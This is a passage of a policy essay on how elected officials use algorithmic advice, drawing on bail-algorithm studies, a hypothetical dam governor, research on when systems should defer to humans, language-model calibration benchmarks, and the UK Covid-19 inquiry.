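By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% of them would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study had 62 judges, so that is about six people.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have succeeded by making good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on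 pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A governor might likewise start rejecting sound recommendations after a flood in a neighboring area.

Research by Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, points to the same weakness. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at almost the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their approach more consistently.

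Yet overruling a poor tool can be right. An analysis of the randomised trial found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than judges made without it, mainly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily. The hotline workers were also right to resist the scores that the glitch had distorted. In Virginia it is hard to say whether judges were right to depart from the tool's advice, because prison and reoffending moved in opposite directions and the answer depends on how they are weighed. Some of the departures there are harder to defend, since Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied.

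Bail is unusual in having a single legal objective. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that raises misconduct is a mistake. A governor's decision to reject the plan that floods 1,000 cheap homes would also count as a mistake if auditors measured only property losses. The study is therefore good evidence against letting officials second-guess a forecast on instinct, but it provides little evidence about officials who accept the forecast and reject the objective.

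Officials can also have extra information and use it badly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research in which people blended their own judgement with the algorithm's even when one of the two deserved much more weight. For example, a system might estimate the chance of dam failure at 10%, while an engineer who has just seen muddy water at the foot of the wall estimates it at 60%. A governor who averages the two to get 35% gives them equal weight, even though the system's estimate may not have accounted for the muddy water.

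### Why override rates prove little

In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks reportedly almost never changed the result. They could have left the results alone because the software's advice was good or because they weren't paying attention.

High rates are no more informative. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Ranking judges by how often they disagreed with the software would therefore not show which of them to trust. The 70% in the randomised trial is also ambiguous, because judges might have made the same choice in many of those cases without seeing the recommendation.

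Judging an override requires knowing what would have happened without it. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody sees whether the algorithm was right to recommend release. Angelova and colleagues found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have behaved well, and that none did worse if every one would have offended. The researchers could narrow that range only because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges therefore release people similar to those whom strict judges detain, and the outcomes of those releases help researchers estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

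Decisions at the dam are in some ways easier to audit than decisions in a courtroom. Once the rain has fallen, engineers can calculate what would have happened if the dam had released 50 instead of 80. Evacuating the town does not affect whether the wall fails, so everyone knows by morning whether the alarm was false. Lowering the reservoir in an emergency is more like detaining a defendant, because if the wall then holds, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have failed.

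A single governor also makes too few decisions to measure the effect of overrides. Suppose, roughly as in the bail study, that about 16% of decisions turn out badly and that allowing overrides changes that rate by 2.4 percentage points. An auditor would need about 3,500 decisions with overrides allowed and another 3,500 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one release a day, that would take 19 years. A court system can pool decisions from dozens of judges, but a region has only one governor at a time, and voters will probably replace that person long before the audit is finished.

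### Recommendations change who expects the blame

An official might follow a recommendation because it contains useful information, or because following it feels safer. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates these motives using a change in Kentucky's bail rules. Before June 2011, judges could hear whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that they not require money bail when the risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave no new prediction to a judge who already knew the risk level.

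Lenient decisions nonetheless rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise came from the law requiring judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Judges could override it with just a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

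Kentucky also shows that a recommendation can influence officials even when they often reject it. Before the law, 32% of defendants received lenient bail, while the new recommendation for it covered 90%. After a 50% rise in lenient bail, judges would still have been demanding money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the state's advice. A judge who rejects advice to be strict takes a bigger risk, possibly including losing the next election. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the decision did not match the risk assessment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formally model a similar idea, treating a recommendation as a default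 that carries a penalty for departing from it. But the Kentucky result may overstate the effect of software alone, because the advice carried the state legislature's authority.

This is probably the closest evidence we have for how a governor would act, who has more to fear from voters than a caseworker does. It also raises the possibility that politicians could use an advisory system to avoid responsibility, which would undermine the main democratic argument for having one.

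Survey experiments suggest that the public still blames officials who follow an algorithm's advice. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In one version the judge had no advice. In others the judge followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation or rejected its recommendation of prison. Participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm had given advice than when the judge had none, by about 9% of the scale if the judge followed it and about 6% if the judge rejected it. The difference between following and rejecting was not statistically significant, and human advice had much the same effect. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge.

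These effects are small, and in a further experiment with about 1,400 people they were smaller and no longer statistically significant. An algorithm probably neither protects an official from blame nor adds much to it. In the further experiment, people who trust experts most put about a third more blame on a judge who rejected the algorithm than people who trust experts least did. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants who blamed the judge more also tended to think the judge should have relied on personal judgement.

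If voters are this indifferent, the Kentucky judges may have been responding to a mostly imaginary threat. But officials act on the blame they expect, and in a real scandal opponents and journalists will publicize a rejected warning. The surveys also tested only one kind of error, releasing someone dangerous, so they don't show how people would treat a governor who evacuated a hospital because a computer wrongly predicted that a dam would fail.

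### Changing how officials receive the advice

Few of the proposals for improving the decisions officials make with algorithms have had their effects measured. One of the larger measured effects comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where adding a recommendation to a prediction shifted 30 to 40% more borderline decisions towards leniency. This suggests that showing officials the prediction alone would leave them considerably freer. The governor would see the expected flood damage and farm losses for several releases, with none marked as recommended. But good recommendations would lose their influence along with bad ones. Kentucky's legislature wanted more lenient bail decisions, and the recommendation helped produce them.

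There is less evidence on requiring officials to record their own judgement first. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a way to measure how far advice then changes that judgement. In its City Manager Game, online participants make a forecast, get a chance to receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. The same could be done at the dam. If the governor first writes 50, the system recommends 80 and the governor settles on 74, the advice has closed 24 of the 30 points between them, or 80%. If a governor's average rises towards 100% over several years, the governor is no longer contributing to the decisions.

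Everyone in the game forecasts before receiving advice, so it measures how far advice moves people but not whether forecasting first makes them harder to mislead. No one has measured that effect in elected officials. Forecasting before each of 1,000 recommendations a year, at two minutes each, would take the governor about 33 hours, and a hurried guess written only to satisfy the procedure would be worthless as a check.

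Feedback may help more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory participants predicted reoffending quite well when they learned after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse in experiments without that feedback. Judges rarely get such feedback, and they can never learn whether the people they detained would have reoffended if released. The governor could get feedback on routine releases if engineers calculated each month what the rejected options would have done. Decisions like the November evacuation are too rare for anyone to learn from practice.

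A court could also let only its best judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct rule for human oversight, because the right amount of discretion depends on the official's skill. Courts would need years of records to identify the skilled judges, and would have to restrict the rest, who are the large majority. Voters choose a governor for reasons other than skill at overriding an algorithm, and nobody can assign the dam decision to a more skilled governor.

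The remaining option is to give the official information the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which an algorithm's predictions improved decisions on average only when the doctors also had contextual information about the patient. The best bail judges also had contextual information that the algorithm lacked. For the dam, this would mean paying an engineer to walk along the foot of the wall each morning and report directly to the governor, without first entering the observations into the system. The drawbacks are the cost of the salary and that the engineer would have nothing to report on most mornings.

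## Whether the system can recognise a situation it was not built for

An engineer at the foot of the dam may spot muddy water, but a region can't assign an engineer to check every decision that software helps to make. Most plans for leaving edge cases to politicians therefore need the system itself to flag those cases. Whether it can depends on what has gone wrong.

### Three ways to fail in new conditions

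An optimiser can fail in a new situation because the data no longer resemble its training data, because its objective leaves out something that now matters, or because the best response is not among the options it ranks.

The May sensor pattern is a problem with the data, since nothing in the dam's records resembles it.

Suppose 3,000 people are camping in a meadow beside the river for a music festival in July. The rain, the reservoir level and the forecast are all ordinary. The system's objective counts only damage to buildings and crops, and the meadow has neither, so the system recommends releasing water that would flood it. Its estimate of the property damage is correct and warrants high confidence.

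Sometimes the best response to a storm is to phone the neighbouring region and ask it to hold back water in its dam upstream. The system ranks only releases between 0 and 200 cubic metres a second, so it can't recommend that call, even if it finds the best release.

An uncertainty estimate covers only the quantities that the system predicts. It can sometimes reveal unfamiliar data, but it can't reveal the festival, because none of the predictions is in doubt. It also can't directly reveal a missing option. However, an alert when even the best release scores much worse than usual would give the governor a reason to look for others.

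### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Declining more cases leaves fewer errors among the rest, so the rule has to balance the two costs. Applied to the dam, it has three steps:

1. The system estimates the probability *p* that its recommendation is wrong.
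2. It multiplies *p* by *L*, the cost of a mistake, to get the expected cost of error.
3. It refers the case to the governor if *pL* is greater than *c*, the cost of a referral.

If a referral costs €2,000 in the governor's and staff's time and a bad release costs €1 million, the system should refer any case with more than a 0.2% chance of error. If a bad release costs only €20,000, the threshold rises to 10%.

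The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose the system estimates the chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 5%. It calculates an expected cost of €1,000 and does not refer the case, but the true expected cost is €50,000. Thresholds as low as 0.2% are also hard to check, because the region would need about 1,500 comparable decisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below that level. Edge cases have no such record, so *p* is least reliable in the cases the rule is meant to catch.

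### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A prediction can be uncertain even when the situation is familiar. If storms followed half of all similar forecasts, nobody can be sure whether one will follow today's. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call declining such a case "ambiguity rejection". They distinguish it from "novelty rejection", which means declining a case because it is too unlike the training data.

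Most prediction models can support only ambiguity rejection, because they learn how outcomes depend on the data but not how common the data are. Novelty rejection needs a model of the data themselves. At the dam, engineers could plot each past morning's pressure against the reservoir level and measure how far today's point lies from its nearest neighbours. They could then choose a distance that 98% of ordinary mornings fall within, and refer any morning beyond it. The May readings would stand out even if the pressure and the level were each normal on their own.

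As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, engineers can add a separate detector like this to any existing system. But the detector has no information about which unfamiliar inputs the system handles badly. A single model of both data and outcomes could do both jobs, but such models are hard to build with many variables.

Many detectors use the prediction model's confidence, or its internal representation of the input, as a sign of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this can't work reliably. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a dog if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats, because the model's confidence measures how strongly the image's features point to one label over the other.

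Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Larger models did better but did not eliminate the problem. Some methods that measure a model's uncertainty about what it has learned became worse at spotting novelty as the amount of familiar data grew. An advisory system that used such a method could therefore become less likely to flag an unfamiliar situation as it was trained on more routine cases.

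Adding a category for "anything else" helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar cases that came later. A model trained with cups and skyscrapers in that category recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A separate detector has a better chance of recognising an unfamiliar situation at a dam with twenty sensors, because the sensor readings are much easier to describe than a photograph. That advantage shrinks if the same adviser also covers hospitals and roads.

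Some methods come with mathematical guarantees. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes conformal abstention, which can cap the share of all cases in which a system gives a wrong answer. If the cap is 5% and the system answers only half the cases, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong. The guarantee also requires new cases to be "exchangeable" with old ones, roughly meaning that they come from the same source in no special order, and an edge case breaks that condition.

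### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, however good or bad the person who receives the case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all mistakes are equally bad, the system should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system is. If the system is 60% sure of a recommendation and the governor is right in 55% of similar cases, the system should keep the case, even though it is not very sure.

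To train such a system, engineers need past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the possible outputs and reward the model for choosing it in cases the expert got right. The model can then specialise in the cases the expert finds hard. At the dam, it might handle rainfall and defer to people on strange noises in the rock.

A governor sees too few edge cases to supply that training data, and the next election may replace the person the system has learned about. People's performance also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues use the expert's recent successes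 and failures to decide when to defer, which improved accuracy in three tasks with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models how performance declines as the workload grows. Both methods would help with a queue of routine referrals, but they would do little for a governor who learns years later, or never, whether an unusual decision was right.

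The method is also hard to reconcile with the democratic case for elected officials. A system that learned that the governor decides badly in storms would stop referring storm decisions to the governor. This may improve accuracy, but voters would lose the accountable decision-maker the arrangement promised them. The governor's choice of which district to flood also can't be scored for accuracy, because it has no correct answer.

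Tests on unfamiliar data are discouraging too. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned-deferral methods with five based on uncertainty estimates, using 101,442 eye images to test glaucoma detection. One of the learned methods tended to defer images of diseased eyes whether or not it classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, it consistently deferred images it would have got right and kept the ones it got wrong. Some uncertainty-based methods held up better. But on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, none of the models classified well enough to make a test of deferral worthwhile.

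### How well current models judge their own reliability

If the adviser is a language model, the governor can ask how sure it is. On factual questions, the answers have quickly become more reliable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models on difficult questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version of the test with the easiest questions removed.

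That model answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and doesn't fully answer about 9%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Argon. A governor choosing an adviser might reasonably accept fewer answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to attach a probability to each of 200 multiple-choice answers. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly reporting 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

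| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| Honest guessing | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The good models were, if anything, underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. This is encouraging, but newer models have since replaced the best ones in the test, and the human baseline was only one volunteer. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, not just how well a model judges what it knows.

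Models are much worse at judging long pieces of work than short answers. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) gave AI agents 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second copy of the same model whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
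| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

When reviewers were told to look for faults, the share of failed tasks to which they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad work about equally, so its estimates became more realistic but did not make failures easier to identify.

Consulting several systems may not solve this for a governor, because three matching recommendations about the dam could reflect one shared mistake. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to predict the outcome before work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those agreements were correct.

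More thinking time may not help either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave better probabilities with standard or high reasoning effort than with low effort. But *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents working on long, specialised tasks overestimated their results on average, and that extra reasoning had almost no effect on this. Task length may explain the difference, and public decisions look more like the long tasks.

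An agent's confidence scores can be useful even when they are too high. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), they help to rank cases but should not be read as probabilities until recalibrated against real outcomes. The region could therefore send the governor the 50 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores each year. This needs only a ranking, whereas Chow's rule needs true probabilities. Recalibration also has limits, as *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that some add-on methods improved confidence estimates on familiar kinds of question but not consistently on new ones.

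These tests all measure whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong by a standard somebody has already set, not whether it would notice that the standard leaves out 3,000 people in tents at a festival. A language model has an advantage over a plain optimiser here, because it could bring up the festival unprompted if the briefing mentioned it.

### Nine real dangers among 209 alarms

Even a good detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose the region extends its adviser to roads, hospitals and schools, and the adviser makes 10,000 recommendations a year. Ten of them concern novel and dangerous situations. The detector catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990.

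| False-alarm rate | Cases sent to the governor | Real dangers among them | Dangers missed | Reading time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 209 | 9 | 1 | 70 hours |
| 0.2% | about 29 | 9 | 1 | 10 hours |

At the higher rate, the governor gets 209 alarms a year, about four a week, and only nine of them, or one in 23, are real. A governor with time to study 50 of the alarms, chosen at random, would see about two of the nine real dangers. At the lower rate, the governor can read every alarm, and nearly a third of them are real.

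Engineers usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which also lets more dangers through. Say the stricter detector catches only six of the ten. It sends the governor about 26 cases, and a governor who recognises 80% of the real dangers among them stops 4.8 a year. The looser detector catches nine, but to stop more than 4.8, the governor must recognise more than 53% of them among 200 false alarms. If long queues wear the governor down as they do radiologists, the stricter detector could leave the region safer even though it misses more dangers.

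Chow's rule can hide this problem. At €2,000 each, the 200 false alarms cost €400,000 a year, which is little compared with the cost of a burst dam. But the region can't buy the governor more hours, so a referral does more harm the longer the queue already is.

The region's engineers could read the alarms first. If they pass on 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the false alarms, the governor receives about 28 cases, of which eight are real. This is almost as good as the detector with the 0.2% rate, and it takes 70 hours of the engineers' time. But unelected staff would then decide which alarms the governor hears about.

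Nobody could be sure that the detector catches 90% of dangerous cases. Its false-alarm rate is easy to measure because there are thousands of ordinary cases, but its misses are hard to find. Only one of the roughly 9,790 cases it clears is dangerous, so a random check of 20 would have a 0.2% chance of finding it. Random checks work well for common errors but are almost useless for errors this rare. Engineers can instead test the detector on simulated emergencies, but only of kinds they have thought of.

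### Who may pull the trigger

The detector is one of several possible triggers. The region could also write a fixed list of subjects that always go to the governor, or give civil servants, affected citizens or the governor the right to call in a case.

| Trigger | Unfamiliar data | Something missing from the objective | A missing option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Sometimes | No | At most a hint, if every option scores badly |
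| A fixed list | Only if the subject is on it | Only if the subject is on it | Only if the subject is on it |
| Civil servants | If they have their own information | If they may question the objective | If they know what else is possible |
| Affected citizens | Rarely | Often, if they see the plan in time | Sometimes |
| The governor | If somebody mentions it | If somebody mentions it | If somebody mentions it |

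A list of cases that must go to the governor works no matter how confident the system is. The entry "any release that floods land open to the public" would have caught the festival even if its author had never thought of festivals. But like the automatic payments Sahm designed for recessions, a list covers only the kinds of danger that somebody foresaw. A long list also brings back the problem of the governor's limited time.

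Civil servants can respond to situations that no list mentions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* supports giving them a role, since it argues that trust should rest mainly on evidence from outside the system rather than on the confidence the system reports. Its formula blends the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process. If the AI recommends a release of 80, the engineers' own method gives 50, and the AI gets a quarter of the weight, the dam releases 57.5. This is a sensible way to handle growing doubt about a number, but it doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to evacuate. Civil servants also have their own interests, so some will refer everything to avoid blame, and others will refer nothing that exposes an earlier mistake.

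*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) discusses simulations that use AI agents to predict how a population will behave. It argues that affected communities might spot failures that technical reviewers miss, because community members know when a model's assumptions don't match how people around them live. It calls for communities to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and to have a formal opportunity to contest the results.

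The argument applies well to the objective. Residents know about the festival and about the families who sleep in a warehouse the property register lists as empty. Luo and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure how often it happens. Contesting a decision also takes time, so the right to do so suits the yearly choice of *w*, when farmers and townspeople have weeks to respond, much better than a release that starts in an hour. Well-organised groups will also use the right more than poor or scattered ones.

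### Deciding on the exception

Whoever sets the detector's threshold has considerable power. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% sends 180 fewer cases a year to the governor, and a supplier could make that change in a software update that no politician reads about.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, put this kind of power at the centre of politics. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* describes this definition as a first step in his attack on the liberal faith in the rule of law. The law can't describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide that one has begun. Mere Orthodoxy's *Carl Schmitt and the Question of Competence* (2008) quotes his view that a constitution can at most indicate who may act.

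By Schmitt's standard, a governor who must wait for the system to refer a case is not in charge, whatever the law says. His claim is a strong argument for letting the governor take up any case at any time. It is also a reason for caution, because a governor who alone decides what counts as exceptional can escape any rule. For example, a governor who wants to please farmers before an election could call a dry fortnight an emergency and suspend the limits on the reservoir.

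Most countries have not accepted that this power must be undivided. About 90% of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), and these specify who may declare an emergency, when, and who then holds which powers. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* calls the defenders of such rules "legalists" and contrasts them with "extralegalists", who think that a serious crisis requires acting outside the law. An old model for the legalists is the Roman Republic, where a consul named the dictator, who normally served for no more than six months. The constitution separated the person who declared the emergency from the person who gained power from it, without having to predict the danger.

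At the dam, "declaring an exception" can mean two things that call for different rules. It can mean sending a decision to a governor who already has the right to make it. Many people should be able to do this easily, because a needless referral only wastes time. Declaring an exception can also mean freeing the governor from limits that normally apply, such as the permitted range of releases. This should require someone else's agreement, perhaps the dam safety director's, and the exemption should expire after a few days unless the regional assembly renews it.

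An extralegalist would object that the director may be unreachable when the wall is about to fail. The region could let the governor act alone then and answer to the assembly within 48 hours. This concedes something to Schmitt, since the governor's own judgement is the only limit for up to two days. But a short exception that others review afterwards is far less dangerous than one the governor can extend at will.

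### Triggers that do not depend on the system

The false-alarm calculation favoured the detector by assuming it could in principle detect all ten dangers. Suppose instead that five involve unfamiliar data and five involve something missing from the objective or the list of options. A detector that catches 90% of the first kind and none of the second finds 4.5 dangers a year on average.

If a fixed list that catches 60% of all ten dangers and an engineer who catches half are added, each working independently of the others and of the detector, the three together find 98% of the dangers with unfamiliar data and 80% of the rest, or 8.9 in total. Without the detector, the list and the engineer would find eight. These catch rates are invented, but they show why adding a second, unrelated way of noticing trouble can help more than improving the first.

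The gain depends on the triggers being independent of the system. A list that relies on the system's own count of people at risk adds little, because the same property register would show nobody on the festival meadow. The engineer's morning walk also adds little if the engineer skips it whenever the screen shows no alert.

I would therefore base referral on a short list of cases, defined by how the decision affects people, and on a civil servant with separate information who can go straight to the governor. I would also add the detector, since it takes few resources, but set it to raise few enough alarms that the governor reads every one. Citizens should be consulted mainly when the region sets the objective and writes the list, because they are the most likely to know what both leave out. The governor needs the power to call any case in for review, but this will rarely catch a hidden failure,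 because a governor calls in only cases that somebody has mentioned. A danger that is on no list, triggers no alert and goes unnoticed by the engineer will be handled as routine, in an advisory system as well as a split one.

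## How elected officials decide in catastrophes

Suppose somebody does notice the danger, and the governor knows the decision is not routine. Defenders of the advisory arrangement say an elected politician is the safest person to make it. Britain's handling of Covid-19 is a good test of that claim, because ministers made the decisions, with advice from scientists and computer models throughout. Ministers heard that advice from people, so the case is better evidence of how politicians act in a catastrophe than of how they respond to a machine.

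### Late in March, later in the autumn

Britain's main advisory body was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gathers experts for a particular crisis and has no power to act. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. One of its subgroups compared epidemic models from several universities. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, took SAGE's conclusions to ministers.

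In November 2025, a public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge, reported on the decisions. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, but that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did "too little, too late".

Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on the findings in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meeting of the emergency committee that month, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

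The UK government asked people to limit their contacts on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett reports that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate comes from modelling, and she warns in the same report that epidemic models handle changes in human behaviour badly. The exact number is uncertain, but an earlier lockdown would almost certainly have saved many lives, because infections were growing exponentially.

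Advisers shared the blame with ministers for the delay in March. Key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, the BBC reports. Vallance said scientists had been "wrong" to think that the government could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. The modelling group was also slow to study lockdowns in detail, though ministers turned out to need them. One of its members, John Edmunds, told the inquiry he had not known whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The advisers had guessed what ministers would tolerate. A binding algorithm that relied on the same models in early March would probably have acted late too.

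In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain that the inquiry never explained why mistaken scientific assumptions went unchallenged. Heneghan has a stake in this dispute because he was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020. But if the advice was wrong, ministers who followed it would have made the same mistakes.

The autumn reflects much worse on the politicians. By then they had better data, more tests and the experience of the spring, and their advisers expected a second wave. England had lifted most restrictions on 4 July, although advisers called this high-risk. Pagel, a member of a group of scientists that often criticised the government, quotes Edmunds's evidence: "We let this second wave happen." Angela McLean, now the government's chief scientific adviser, said she and her colleagues "could see what was coming"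 and did not understand why the government failed to act.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* compares the four governments' choices that autumn.

| | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| England | Limited gatherings to six people, then introduced local tiers of restrictions | A national lockdown on 5 November |
| Wales | Heard on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October | Too little reduction in the spread of the virus |
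| Northern Ireland | Introduced four weeks of restrictions when advisers wanted six, and later let them lapse for a week | A 25% rise in cases that coincided with the lapse |
| Scotland | Quickly introduced strict local measures | Slower growth in cases and no national lockdown that autumn |

The nations differed in population density and initial number of infections, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, elected officials with broadly similar scientific advice acted at very different speeds. In December, all four governments, even Scotland's, reacted late to a more transmissible variant.

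Ministers had to consider schools, jobs and other illnesses, while SAGE advised only on the science. That is a good reason to let politicians decide, but it does little to excuse the delay. Hallett concludes that a short lockdown in September or early October could have made the November one shorter and less severe, or even unnecessary, so waiting probably made things worse for schools and businesses as well as for patients.

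### What ministers understood

Infections that double every four days more than triple in a week and grow elevenfold in two. A minister who doesn't grasp this will underestimate how far infections will grow while the government waits for one more set of figures. In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his private notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". He had written earlier that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual in this, and Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary at the time, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

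Ministers also confused scenarios with forecasts. "If the dam fails at midnight, the water will reach the hospital in 20 minutes" is a scenario, whereas "The dam will probably fail at midnight" is a forecast. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown in public. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for predictions they had never made. A computer adviser would have the same problem if it gave the governor a figure without labelling it as a scenario or a forecast.

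The more surprising failure was over values, where elected officials have their strongest claim to decide. Advisers often did not know what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. A member of the Welsh advisory group asked at his first meeting what the strategy was, and was told that it was essentially to reduce harm. This was too vague to serve as an objective, because a lockdown reduces some harms and increases others. An optimiser can't run without a stated objective, so ministers would have had to choose one to use it. A language model would probably have given an answer anyway, based on priorities that nobody had approved.

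SAGE's minutes gave ministers one agreed view, which usually left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, warned that this gives policymakers too few options and steers their decisions. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, thought the alternative was worse because a prime minister who received several conflicting opinions would ask the two chief advisers which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. Hallett sides mostly with Van-Tam, but wants future minutes to report how confident the experts are and to include a range of options. For the governor, that would mean three or four costed responses to the storm, each with an estimate of how uncertain it is.

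### "Following the science"

Ministers often said they were "following the science". Hallett found that the phrase gave the false impression that SAGE's advice alone determined the decisions. According to the inquiry's summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the government strengthened this impression by being less open about the economic and social advice it had received.

The public then directed some of its anger at the scientists. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, told the inquiry about a late 2021 press survey in which three-quarters of the advisers reported significant abuse, including death threats. In its submission, the Office argues that elected politicians are responsible for balancing competing considerations, and that the phrase is unhelpful if it obscures this.

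The phrase may also have protected ministers from blame, as the state's recommendation may have protected the Kentucky judges, because voters couldn't tell whether the advice or the ministers' judgement was at fault.

Publishing the advice helps. SAGE published its minutes and evidence, and the Government Office for Science says ministers should not feel this limits their freedom to weigh other factors. A governor could publish each emergency recommendation with a short explanation of why the government accepted or rejected it. Residents would then know that the system estimated a 40% chance of failure and that the governor judged this too low to move the hospital.

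### Voters reward relief more than preparation

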